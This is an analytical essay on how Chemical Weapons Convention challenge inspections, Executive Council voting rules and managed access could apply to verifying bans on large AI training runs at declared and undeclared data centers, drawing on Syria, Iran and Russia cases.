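# Chemical Weapons Convention Challenge Inspections and Managed Access as a Model for AI Data Centers

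## What a challenge inspection is, and what an AI cluster has to hide

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and gives international inspectors the right to check that members comply. It took effect on 29 April 1997, and almost every state has joined it. Each member undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any it already holds, along with the plants that made them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 covered only use in war. The Convention's wording also rules out use in civil wars and even in retaliation, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*.

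The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the inspections. Its secretariat employs the inspectors, its Director-General gives each team its instructions, and an Executive Council of 41 member states oversees the work.

The definition of a weapon makes that work awkward. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* counts toxic chemicals and their precursors as weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and keeps them in types and quantities that fit it. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against gas. The same drum of precursor can therefore be lawful at a pesticide plant and a weapon at an artillery depot, so an inspector who has identified the chemical still has to find out what its owner intends to use it for.

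### Three kinds of visit

Nearly all OPCW inspections are routine. Within 30 days of joining, a state must declare any chemical weapons it has. It also reports its former weapons plants and the civilian factories that handle chemicals on the treaty's lists. Inspectors visit to check the declaration, and for some sites the state and the OPCW settle the details beforehand in a facility agreement. Because routine inspections cover only declared sites, a state that means to cheat will leave the incriminating site off the list.

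Article IX fills the gap with the challenge inspection. The Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines it as the inspection of "any facility or location" in the territory of one member (the inspected state), or anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control, at the request of another (the requesting state). The site may be military, and the inspected state need not have declared it. The US government's analysis counts military bases abroad and occupied territory as places under a state's control. The OPCW supplies the inspectors, and the requesting state may only send an observer. The Executive Council can stop a request, which gives the inspected state some protection. During an inspection, the inspected state may also hide sensitive things unrelated to the allegation, under rules called managed access. As far as the public record shows, no state has requested a challenge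 inspection in the almost thirty years the Convention has been in force.

Finally, investigations of alleged use follow a reported attack. Investigators look for traces of the attack, so their part of the annex has headings for sampling, interviews and enlargement of the site. The part on challenge inspections instead has headings for perimeters, exit monitoring and managed access, because inspectors have to negotiate access with a host who will behave much the same way whether guilty or innocent but secretive.

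*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling the hardware behind advanced AI, six of which include challenge inspections. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explicitly model their challenge inspections on the Convention. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of AI far smarter than people, but the definitions in their draft treaty can be useful to readers who don't share that aim.

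### What an AI cluster does

A cluster is a large number of AI chips wired together so they can work on one job. A common measure of its size is the H100-equivalent, named after an NVIDIA chip that performs about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. A cluster's workload is the computation it is running at any moment.

The two main AI workloads are training and inference. To create a model through training, the chips process a very large amount of text or other data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference uses a finished model to answer a question or carry out a task, and does not change the weights. Developers keep adjusting a model after its first training, which blurs the distinction slightly. Scher and colleagues count all of these adjustments as training, including fine-tuning for a special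 purpose.

The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The total depends on how many chips the run used, how fast they ran and for how long.

Today's leading chips can both train models and run them. As with a drum of chemical precursor, counting the chips does not reveal what their owner uses them for.

### What is worth stealing there

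The first thing an AI cluster has to hide is its models' weights. At 16-bit precision each weight takes up two bytes, so a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive the size of a bank card. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run or alter the model without paying to train it. Because the owner still has the original, they may not notice the theft. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* draws a similar contrast between data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and share, and computing hardware, which is physical and which governments can restrict. Chemical inspectors can also learn trade secrets, but they can't carry away the plant itself.

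The training code is also sensitive, because it shows a competitor the model's architecture, how its makers selected the data, and how they split the work among thousands of chips. The training data may be private, expensive to assemble, or both. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require a state that plans even a medium-sized training run to show officials all of the code and data under supervision, though inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of the building. That is a lot to ask of a rival, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

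A commercial cluster also handles its customers' data, including contracts, source code and medical questions. A promise between governments does not make those customers more willing to let a foreign inspector read it.

On a military cluster, the workload itself may be secret, and so may more basic facts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that information such as a facility's location or computing capacity can reveal other things of strategic value. Even an inspector who sees no screens and only counts racks learns something a defence ministry might prefer to keep secret.

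### What an agreement might limit

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect a future agreement to forbid data centers that exceed some limit on size or networking, and training runs that exceed some number of FLOP or use prohibited data or algorithms. Counting equipment does much to reveal an oversized data center, but detecting a prohibited training run requires knowing what the chips computed.

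Proposals to ban large training runs set very different thresholds. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the four that give a figure range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Scher and colleagues propose the lowest limit, 10^24 FLOP, and would also require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. They concede that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and say they prefer to err on the low side. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and so would have exceeded their limit.

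A ban on training runs needs a hardware rule to back it up. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips would need two years at full speed to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a cluster small enough to escape the rule would be too slow to matter much.

Other proposals do not limit FLOP. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers suggested that for perhaps ten years manufacturers stop making chips that can train models and make only chips that run existing ones, as two of them explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from the end of November, favours limits on measured capability, mainly using perplexity (a score for how well a model predicts text). To enforce such a limit, someone has to test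 the model itself, which brings an outsider closer to the weights. A FLOP limit applies to the quantity of computation, which an inspector could conceivably check without examining the model.

At the end of November 2026, no AI agreement in force appears to give anyone a right of inspection, and the United States and China have agreed to much less than that. Their mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents was still not operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The accord in that headline commits ten countries to protect their supply chains, partly against theft and smuggling of the technology. A few days later, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US,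 China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

Research on how the United States and China might check each other's promises has continued regardless. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing, as well as involvement from public authorities and industry. An inspection of an AI cluster is therefore a thought experiment for now, and it helps to specify the details.

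### One building, two versions

A building that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents, in 1,250 servers of eight chips each, would draw about 10 megawatts. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, it would cover about 2,000 square metres, and its cooling plant would look out of place on such a small building. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide.

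This size is also near the limit of what satellites can detect. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure rests on one study, in which a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. That is limited evidence, and nobody was trying to hide those buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site ten times larger might escape notice if it were deliberately concealed.

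Another state now alleges that this cluster, referred to below as the flagged cluster, has carried out a training run of more than 10^24 FLOP, which an agreement between the two states forbids. The cluster's chips together perform about 9.9 × 10^18 operations a second at their rated speed, so a run that just exceeds the limit takes about 28 hours. It takes about 56 hours at half the rated speed, which Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate the cost of training runs.

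Those times are so short that the run may well have ended before the requesting state finishes drafting its complaint, leaving inspectors to look for evidence of a past event. They also make it harder for an innocent host to clear itself. A month of operation has room for about 25 runs of this size, so a banned run would need only 4 percent of the month's capacity, and a host that accounted for nine-tenths of its chips' work would still not have ruled one out.

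In the first version of the example, the building is a declared commercial cluster. A company runs it, and its government has reported it under the agreement. Nobody disputes that it exists or how many chips it contains. The company says the cluster serves customers and does some small, permitted training, and the only dispute is whether that is true. The secrets are weights, code, data and customers' traffic, and most of them belong to private parties.

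In the second version, the same servers are on a military base, and the government has never declared them. It may describe the building as something else. The presence of the chips could itself be a breach. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors who found three of those eight-chip servers outside a monitored facility would have found a violation. That would not settle the allegation, though, because the government might admit to an unreported cluster that sifts intercepted messages and still deny that it trained anything. It would also have far more to conceal than the company does, starting with the purpose of the building.

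In both versions, the inspectors must determine whether a training run of more than 10^24 FLOP took place on these chips. They need an answer that the requesting state can believe, but they must not leave with anything else of value. That includes weights, code, data, anything that passed between the cluster and its customers, and knowledge of what the military was computing if it was not the banned run. Meeting either requirement alone would be much easier. A host could give the inspectors their best chance of an answer by opening every file and log, but that would also give them the model. Stopping them at the gate would protect the host's secrets but leave the suspicion unresolved.

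## Who can demand an inspection and who can stop it

Before anyone can inspect the flagged cluster, one government has to accuse another of breaking the agreement. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accuser doesn't need another state's support, and it doesn't have to show that the suspected weapons threaten it in particular. Article IX of the treaty, as published by the OPCW, limits the inspection to resolving questions about possible non-compliance and obliges the accused state to admit the inspectors. By contrast, states can refuse some inspections under the treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*.

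Only states can demand a challenge inspection. If OPCW inspectors notice something odd on a routine visit and the host can't explain it, the secretariat must tell the Executive Council, but a government still has to make the accusation. Under the same rule for AI data centers, an engineer who knew about a secret training run would have to convince a government to demand an inspection.

States should first try to settle the matter by asking questions "whenever possible". The other state then has 10 days to answer, whether the question comes directly or through the Council. In its analysis, the US government treats this step as optional, so a state can go straight to an inspection. For an AI cluster, the choice would depend on what the accuser hopes to find. A building full of chips will probably still be there after 10 days, but the host might delete the records of a training run after learning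 from the question which ones matter.

The accusation is against a state, whoever owns the building. If an American company runs a cluster in another country, that country is normally the inspected state. Military bases abroad are more complicated. Masahiko Asada, a professor of international law at Kyoto University, gives the example of the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay in his chapter of *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, edited by Thakur and Haru (2006). The United States has jurisdiction and control there, while Cuba keeps "ultimate sovereignty". Cuba could demand an inspection of the base, and the United States would then be the inspected state. As the host, Cuba would have to help the inspectors, which Asada expects it would do happily.

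If the base is in a country outside the Convention, the state that runs it has a weaker duty. It must take "all necessary measures" to get the inspectors in and, if it fails, show that it took those measures. An AI agreement that began with only a few members would leave many countries outside it, and a military cluster in a friendly non-member country would be harder to inspect than the same cluster at home.

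### What the request must contain

Part X of the Convention's verification annex, published as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the detailed rules. The requesting state must name the state to be inspected, the point of entry and its own observer, and give the size and type of the site. It must also state which provision the accused state may have broken, describe the nature and circumstances of the suspected breach, and provide "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion.

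Before requesting a challenge inspection, a state can ask the Director-General whether the secretariat is ready to act immediately. It then sends the request to the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time. The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour, checks that it meets the requirements, and helps the state correct it if it doesn't. The Director-General cannot reject a complete request at this step because the evidence seems weak.

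A request to inspect the flagged cluster might describe a data center of about 2,000 square metres that draws 10 megawatts. It would cite the article that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and allege that one took place in the first half of March. The supporting information might be a satellite image of the cooling plant and shipping records for 1,250 servers.

The wording of the request matters because the Director-General turns it into the inspectors' mandate, and the inspectors may collect only facts that bear on the allegation. An undated allegation of "illegal training" could give them a reason to ask for every log in the building, rather than only those from the fortnight of the alleged run. An AI agreement could protect a good deal of secret material just by requiring the accuser to name a period and a type of run.

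According to the US government, a state requesting an inspection can withhold sensitive intelligence, because the treaty requires it to provide only "all appropriate information." Asada is less sure that the phrase settles the matter, and thinks the amount of evidence a state needs in practice will depend heavily on how the Council makes its decision.

Members must also refrain from "unfounded" requests and take care to avoid abuse. The only advance check on this duty is the Council's brief chance to stop a request. After the inspection, the Council considers whether the requesting state abused its right and, if so, whether that state should pay some of the cost.

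The accuser may withhold the location at first, as long as the Director-General can pass it to the inspected state at least 12 hours before the team reaches the point of entry. The location should be precise, with a site diagram and coordinates to the nearest second if possible. A second of latitude is about 31 metres, so these coordinates could pick out the example building, which would be about 45 metres on each side if square.

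Withholding the location helps the accuser. Council members see the request as soon as it comes in, so an accused state on the Council learns of it then, possibly days before its formal notice. Without the location, it may not know which site to clean up. This would work less well for AI, because a government with only one secret 10-megawatt cluster would recognise it from the size and type of the site.

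### The inspectors and the observer

The Director-General chooses the inspection team from inspectors the OPCW has designated for challenge inspections. He or she keeps the team as small as the job allows and may not include a national of the requesting state or the inspected state.

This rule would be harder to follow in a dispute between the United States and China about AI. Scher and colleagues estimate from published contributor lists that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and every company whose list they use is American or Chinese. Excluding both nationalities would rule out a large share of the people who have worked on a big training run. An inspectorate could hire and train data center engineers from other countries, but it would have to start well before the first inspection request.

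The requesting state may also propose an observer, either one of its own nationals or someone from a third country. The host should normally accept the proposed observer. It can refuse, but the final report must record the refusal. The observer arrives at the same point of entry as the team and can go with it to the site's perimeter, but the host decides how much further the observer can go. The observer may make recommendations, which the team can ignore. The requesting state pays for the observer's trip.

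At an AI cluster, the observer could be a serious source of leaks. Throughout the inspection, the observer has the right to talk to the requesting state's embassy, using communications the host must supply. The team must also keep the observer informed about how the inspection is going and what it has found. So although the requesting state's citizens can't serve on the team, one of them may be at the perimeter, passing on its findings by phone. If those findings cover how the company connects its chips, the requesting state may hear about it before the host has had any chance to ask for changes to the report. Refusing the observer would prevent this, but it would also make an innocent host look guilty. An AI agreement could instead limit the observer to updates on whether the host is cooperating, and leave the findings for the report.

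### Thirty-one votes to stop an inspection

Preparations begin once the request is in order, and they continue unless the Executive Council votes to stop the inspection within 12 hours after receiving the request. To stop it, three quarters of all Council members must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Convention. The requesting and inspected states can't take part in the decision, although the US government says they may attend the meeting if they belong to the Council.

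Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, which is three quarters of the Council's 41 members, rounded up. Because the threshold is based on all members, not just those who vote, a member that abstains or misses the meeting in effect supports the inspection, as Asada points out. If eleven members do so, the inspection goes ahead. If both parties to the dispute sit on the Council, only 39 members can vote, and nine abstentions or absences among them are enough.

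The way Council seats are divided among regions makes 31 votes even harder to get. Africa and Asia have nine seats each, Latin America and the Caribbean have seven, and Eastern Europe has five. Western Europe and a few other countries, including the United States, share ten, and the last seat rotates between Asia and Latin America. The three largest groups together can't reach 31, so an accused state needs votes from at least four of the five groups within 12 hours. Its supporters may also have to argue its case without knowing which site the accuser wants inspected, because the Director-General can tell the Council the location after the 12 hours are over.

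This rule was a compromise. According to the US government's analysis, certain developing countries feared abuse and wanted the Council to decide whether each inspection should go ahead, while the United States and others wanted inspections to be automatic. The result is much closer to the American position, and the US government acknowledges in its analysis that the short deadline and high majority could make an inspection difficult to stop.

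If the Council had to approve each inspection under its ordinary rule for matters of substance, an inspection would need the support of two thirds of all members, or 28 votes. Suppose that 20 members want an inspection, 12 oppose it and nine abstain. It would fail by eight votes under that rule, but it goes ahead under the Convention's actual rule because its opponents are 19 votes short of the 31 needed to stop it.

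### The case for each rule

Asada sees deterrence as the main purpose of challenge inspections, and deterrence requires a real possibility of an inspection at any time. An approval vote weakens deterrence because a government considering cheating can count its supporters on the Council in advance. Asada also thinks that a vote to stop an inspection shifts the debate to whether the request is frivolous or abusive. Unless someone makes a persuasive case that it is, the inspection will be hard to block. In an approval vote, the accuser has to persuade the Council and may have to reveal intelligence it would prefer to keep secret.

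The argument for an approval vote is that an unjustified inspection can do harm that no later ruling can undo. The Convention doesn't limit how many inspections a state may request or receive, so a hostile government could in principle keep requesting them. Making that government pay for the inspectors' time would not recover a secret the inspectors had already seen. According to the US government, the negotiators gave the worried developing countries some reassurance in another way, by writing into the treaty an explicit right for the accused state to demonstrate its compliance.

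The same balance may not suit AI, because a bad inspection that exposed a model's weights could do much more harm. But an approval vote would only make such exposure less frequent, and even a well-founded inspection may do the host too much harm if inspectors can't visit a cluster without endangering the weights. The case for a vote is much weaker if managed access does keep the weights safe, because a frivolous inspection is then mostly a nuisance.

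### What the draft AI agreements would do

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty has at least two versions, and both allow a challenge inspection only if the Executive Council approves it. Article X of the version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires a majority of the Council. The version in the paper by Scher and colleagues requires consensus, and the Council's only initial members are the United States and China.

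The paper is probably the later version, because the book came out in September 2025 and the paper cites a web page accessed on 15 November 2025. The website version has no date, though, so the order isn't certain.

The paper's rule would let either country veto an inspection of itself. The Convention requires the two states in a dispute to stay out of the decision. The draft has no equivalent rule, and one wouldn't work on a Council of two. If both countries stood aside, nobody would be left to vote, and if only the accused did, the accuser would approve its own request. Majority voting wouldn't remove the veto either, because a majority of two is two. It would make a difference only on a larger Council, such as one with 41 members, where approval would take 21 votes.

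Scher and colleagues give the United States and China a veto because they think no AI agreement is viable without both, and that powerful states will join only if the terms suit their security and economic interests. But they call challenge inspections a "critical function", because parties that see no credible threat of detection may fear that their rivals will cheat. The veto removes much of the threat of detection for the two countries that lead in AI. In their survey of verification methods, Wasil and colleagues class data center inspections among the methods that need the suspected state's approval. That is true of Scher and colleagues' rule for the United States and China, but not of the Convention.

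| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Website version | Paper by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council vote | 31 of 41 members can stop an inspection | A majority must approve | All members must approve |
| If the Council is deadlocked | The inspection goes ahead | No inspection | No inspection |
| Accused state's vote | Excluded | Article X does not exclude it | Counts, if it is a member |
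| Yearly limit | None | 20 in one party's territory | 20 in one party's territory |
| Choice of inspectors | Director-General | Both sides approve the team | Both sides approve the team |

The two versions are otherwise very similar. Both call for "credible information" about dangerous AI activities, and both let the Council propose an inspection without waiting for a party to ask. The host must give access within 24 hours of the Council's decision. Inspectors may pass on only information relevant to the agreement.

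Both sides must approve the team, which gives the host another chance to stall. To limit this, the drafts would have the treaty's own staff work with the parties to maintain lists of approved inspectors. That should help if the lists are long and a state can't remove names once it learns of a request, but neither draft includes such a rule.

The limit of 20 inspections a year in a territory, or about one every 18 days, protects a state against harassment. But the limit counts inspections no matter who requests them, so a cheating state's allies could use up the year's allowance on harmless buildings. The Council would have to approve each inspection. Under the consensus rule, the United States or China could veto these requests. Under the majority rule, a large enough group of allies could get them approved. The Council can raise the limit, but under either rule this takes the same kind of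 vote as approving an inspection.

### Independent checks by the United States and China

Under a provision in the paper that Article X of the website version lacks, the United States and China each run their own verification effort, built on their intelligence services, and the treaty's technical body must give them all the information it receives or produces. When a permitted training run needs approval, another article requires inspectors from both countries to be on site and approve it in writing.

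For a declared cluster, this could make up for much of what the veto takes away. If the company in the first version of the example reported its permitted training honestly, American and Chinese inspectors would already have been in the building. They would not necessarily know what the chips did on other days, but they would know the site and its staff. But nobody would have invited inspectors to the secret military cluster, and if the host vetoed a challenge inspection there, its rival would have to rely on satellites, informants and spies.

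The duty to share information could also discourage accusations. If China gave the technical body evidence of a secret American cluster, the draft, read literally, would require the body to pass it to the United States, since the body may not "filter or withhold" anything from either country. Scher and colleagues want intelligence services to trust the body with their information, and say that the risk to the services' methods must be minimal. But a service seems unlikely to trust it with evidence against either country when both receive everything. The Convention seems better on this point because it lets the accuser decide how much to put in its request.

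### A weak request and a sound one

Suppose that a state whose AI companies are falling behind alleges that a banned run took place at the declared commercial cluster, but its real aim is to learn how the company trains its models. Its only evidence is that the cluster could complete such a run in 56 hours at half speed, and that the cluster's power use stayed high for a whole weekend. A busy inference service might show the same pattern, and the state could say much the same about any cluster of this size.

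Under the Convention's rule, this inspection would probably go ahead. The request alleges a breach that the agreement covers and that the cluster could be used to commit. Some members of the Council will suspect the motive, but 31 of them would have to be confident enough to vote against the inspection within 12 hours. The accuser might have to pay for the inspection, but that wouldn't deter it much, because the bill would be small compared with the value of a leading model. The company would have to rely almost entirely on managed access to protect its secrets.

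A majority vote on a large Council would offer better protection, at least if the members voted on the evidence. Under the paper's consensus rule, the United States and China can each veto an inspection on their own territory, but an inspection in France needs only the approval of those two governments. Both might like a closer look at a French competitor, and both would receive the results. France could reject the proposed inspectors, but it would have no say in whether the evidence was good enough.

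For the second test, suppose a great power is hiding the undeclared cluster on one of its military bases. Its rival has shipping records for the servers, thermal images of the building, and an engineer who saw the banned run begin. Under the Convention's rule, the rival can leave the engineer out of its request. The great power has no vote, and 31 other members are unlikely to call the remaining evidence frivolous. The great power might still turn the inspectors away at the airport, but it would then be openly breaking the treaty, and the other members could judge for themselves why it had refused.

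With a majority vote, the accuser would have to persuade governments that trade with the great power or depend on it for protection. The engineer's account might convince them, but using it could endanger the engineer. Under the consensus rule, if the great power is the United States or China, it can block the inspection by voting no, whatever the engineer's account contains. Because the veto is lawful, the other members could infer very little from it. An innocent government with other secrets on the base would also have good reason to block the inspection.

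Requiring a vote to stop an inspection, with both parties excluded, therefore handles the sound request much better. An AI agreement might reduce the rule's weakness against frivolous requests by letting a simple majority stop an inspection of a declared cluster, where monitoring already provides some assurance, and keeping the three-quarters rule for undeclared sites. With a Council of 41, the company in the first test would then need 21 votes to stop the inspection instead of 31. Abstentions would still help the accuser, so some weak requests could still succeed.

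Under the paper's draft, the rival would need the accused state's agreement to inspect the base, but it has another option. A party with credible evidence of a serious violation may take "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes, without the accused state's agreement or the Council's prior approval. Scher and colleagues describe these actions as a last resort, normally after measures such as sanctions, and the Council reviews them afterwards.

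## Why no state has requested one

The Convention's rules make a challenge inspection easy to start, but no government has ever requested one. The latest official confirmation appears to be from July 2025, when the Director-General confirmed in the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) that members had requested none since 1997. There is no sign of a request since then. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents* lists papers from mid-September to early November 2026, and none of the titles mentions a request, although the catalogue is incomplete.

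Members have also never requested a formal investigation of alleged use. Instead, they have asked the OPCW for ad hoc operations in countries including Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Governments have therefore bypassed more than one part of the Convention, so reasons specific to challenge inspections can't fully explain why no state has requested one.

### Iran and Guantánamo Bay

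In 2000 the United States said publicly that Iran was still making chemical weapons and held several thousand tonnes of chemical agent, some of it in weapons. Iran denied breaking the treaty. The United States repeated the accusation but never requested an inspection, as Tucker noted in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002), the proceedings of a workshop for arms control experts.

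The American government wasn't opposed to challenge inspections in principle. In January 2002 John Bolton, then under secretary of state for arms control, said they might sometimes be the best way to resolve doubts about compliance. According to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2019 article by Greengarden, a law student, Tucker suspected that the United States was reluctant to reveal the intelligence behind its accusation.

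Cuba accused the United States of breaking the Convention at Guantánamo Bay, and it didn't request an inspection either. Its reasons are unclear. Inspectors could probably have reached the base, but Cuba may not have expected them to find anything. An inspection might end an accusation that a government with weak evidence could otherwise repeat for years.

### Syria after Douma

On 7 April 2018 a helicopter dropped a cylinder of chlorine on a residential building in the rebel-held town of Douma, killing about 43 people. Western governments blamed the Syrian government. A week later the United States, France and Britain fired more than 100 missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons.

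The OPCW had already sent its fact-finding mission, a team it set up in 2014 to establish whether attacks in Syria involved toxic chemicals. Explosives and a hostile crowd kept the team out of Douma for almost a week after it arrived in Syria. The team eventually concluded that the attackers had used a chemical containing reactive chlorine, but its mandate didn't allow it to identify them.

Greengarden argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection instead of launching missiles. His best example is the Barzah research centre, which 76 of the missiles hit. OPCW inspectors had visited it twice in 2017, under a special decision of the Executive Council, and saw no violations of the Convention. But Syria had more than five weeks' warning of the first visit, and the inspectors didn't see every area. A challenge inspection would have given Syria much less time to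 clean up, and the United States could have sent an observer.

The American defence department described the strikes as a response to Syria's continued use of chemical weapons. If the aim was to punish Syria, an inspection would not have achieved it. The three governments also said they were confident of their evidence, so they may have felt they had nothing to learn from an inspection.

Other countries concentrated on naming the attackers. A joint team of the UN and the OPCW did this until 2017, when Russia blocked the Security Council from renewing its mandate. In November 2018 OPCW members agreed to fund a team of their own, as C&EN reported in *Effort to eliminate chemical weapons gets budget amid difficult talks* (2018). In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote and to sit on the Executive Council, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group.

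### Russia

Britain says Russian agents used the nerve agent Novichok on British soil in 2018, in an attack that led to the death of Dawn Sturgess. Identifying the poison did not require an inspection in Russia, because the victims and the contaminated places were in Britain, which could invite the OPCW to take samples.

Of these disputes, the case of Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, has come closest to a challenge inspection. In March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom sent questions to Russia through the Executive Council, which is the optional step before an inspection. They believe that Russia killed him with epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs. France (2026) told the Council that the five states had asked how Navalny came to receive the toxin in a state prison and what Russia had done to find those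 responsible. They also asked how long Russia had run a weapons programme based on epibatidine, and why it hadn't declared the programme.

The last two questions assume that the programme exists, so an answer was never likely to satisfy both sides. Russia replied on 13 March, within the ten-day limit, and France wrote to the OPCW again on 4 May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026). No inspection request seems to have followed. To make one, the five governments would have to name a site, which may be difficult because a laboratory that makes a few doses of poison can be very small.

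The accusations about Ukraine are on a larger scale. By October 2025, Ukraine had reported more than 10,000 breaches since the 2022 invasion, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. Three OPCW reports have confirmed that CS, a tear gas the Convention bans as a method of warfare, was present on the battlefield. Britain still wasn't asking for a challenge inspection in November 2026, when the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* praised a new Ukrainian national report and called for the OPCW to identify those responsible.

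A challenge inspection would do little to show whether Russian soldiers have fired grenades containing CS, a tear gas, in Ukraine. Ukraine can invite experts to the parts of the front that it holds. Police forces may lawfully keep CS, so finding grenades in a Russian depot wouldn't show that soldiers had fired any.

### Which explanations fit

A state that requests an inspection takes a serious risk, because the inspectors may find nothing. Asada, quoted by Greengarden, warns that an inspection could in effect declare the accused state innocent while others still doubt its innocence. Greengarden replies that the accuser can ask again. The Convention allows that, but a second request after a clean report would look more like harassment.

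Events in Syria since Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024 suggest that this risk was real, and that an inspection could have gone to the wrong site and helped Assad. Inspectors and the new authorities have found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons. But the OPCW learned of at least one suspicious site only in August 2025, from the old regime's own weapons experts (OPCW 2026). American officials had said in 2018 that Syria's stocks were scattered far beyond the three bombed sites, some of them in schools and blocks of flats.

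The need to protect intelligence sources is a plausible reason in Iran's case, where the evidence was secret. It explains much less about Syria in 2018. The United States bombed three sites there, so it was willing to reveal that it knew about them. Greengarden also points to thousands of videos of attacks and their victims, but these are evidence of use and would not have shown inspectors where the government kept its stocks.

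Tucker also lists fear of retaliation as a consideration. The United States has many secret military sites, and Iran could have answered an American request with one of its own. Greengarden suggests that several states make a request together, as the five did with their questions to Russia, so that no single state is an obvious target. He also expects the Executive Council to block a retaliatory request as frivolous, which seems too optimistic. He argues that eleven friendly members could keep the Council from blocking an American request, but eleven members could do the same for a Syrian one.

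*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) argues that governments don't invoke formal challenge inspections when the violator has a great power behind it. Syria, which Russia protected, fits this explanation well. But no state has requested a challenge inspection of a country without such an ally either, so the Convention's record can't show that the ally makes the difference.

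Russia's influence inside the OPCW also has limits. In 2019 it tried to block a budget that paid for the new attribution team and lost by 106 votes to 19, as Delfi reported in *Rusijai nepavyko užblokuoti naujo tyrimo dėl cheminių ginklų Sirijoje* (2019). It has since failed three times in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session*. It could not gather the 31 votes needed to stop an inspection. Russia can block consequences later, in the Security Council, where it and China vetoed sanctions on Syria. A state that expects a veto has less reason to request an inspection first.

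The best-supported explanation is that governments had easier options. The Director-General gave much the same account in a July 2025 note, saying that members with compliance concerns asked for ad hoc operations. This also explains why nobody has requested a formal investigation of alleged use. But such operations depend on a chemical attack that leaves evidence where inspectors can go, so the explanation doesn't fit the US accusation against Iran, which concerned a hidden stockpile and came 14 years before the fact-finding mission existed.

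A legal dispute gives accused states another way to delay. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust every form of consultation before it can demand an inspection. The European Union replies that the negotiators deliberately weakened the wording on consultation from "shall" to "should, whenever possible". The EU has the better argument, but a government that wants to avoid a confrontation can always prolong consultations by asking another question.

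The cases suggest that governments held back for two different reasons. After a chemical attack, they had less confrontational ways to establish the facts. When they suspected a secret stockpile, they either didn't know exactly where to look or didn't want to explain how they knew. Each year that passes probably makes a first request harder because, as Tucker argued, the process becomes more politically charged and the accuser has more to prove.

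### Whether an unused right can deter

A more favourable explanation is that governments obey the Convention because they expect inspectors to catch violations, so nobody needs to request an inspection. Bolton called challenge inspections a deterrent as well as a way to find facts, and almost every state has joined the treaty without drawing a serious accusation.

Syria is strong evidence that the deterrent can fail. It joined the convention in 2013, declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and kept others hidden until Assad's government fell eleven years later. Either the threat of a challenge inspection didn't worry Assad, or he believed he could hide the weapons from one. The threat may still have deterred other governments, which would have no reason to disclose that they had considered cheating.

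Better evidence may exist in Syria. The OPCW is in contact with people who worked on the old weapons programme, and they could say whether anyone planned for a short-notice inspection. If officials moved stocks or kept them small because inspectors might arrive within days, the right to request an inspection had some effect even unused. If they never discussed the possibility, it probably had none. American files on Iran might show whether officials there drafted a request and, if so, why they dropped it.

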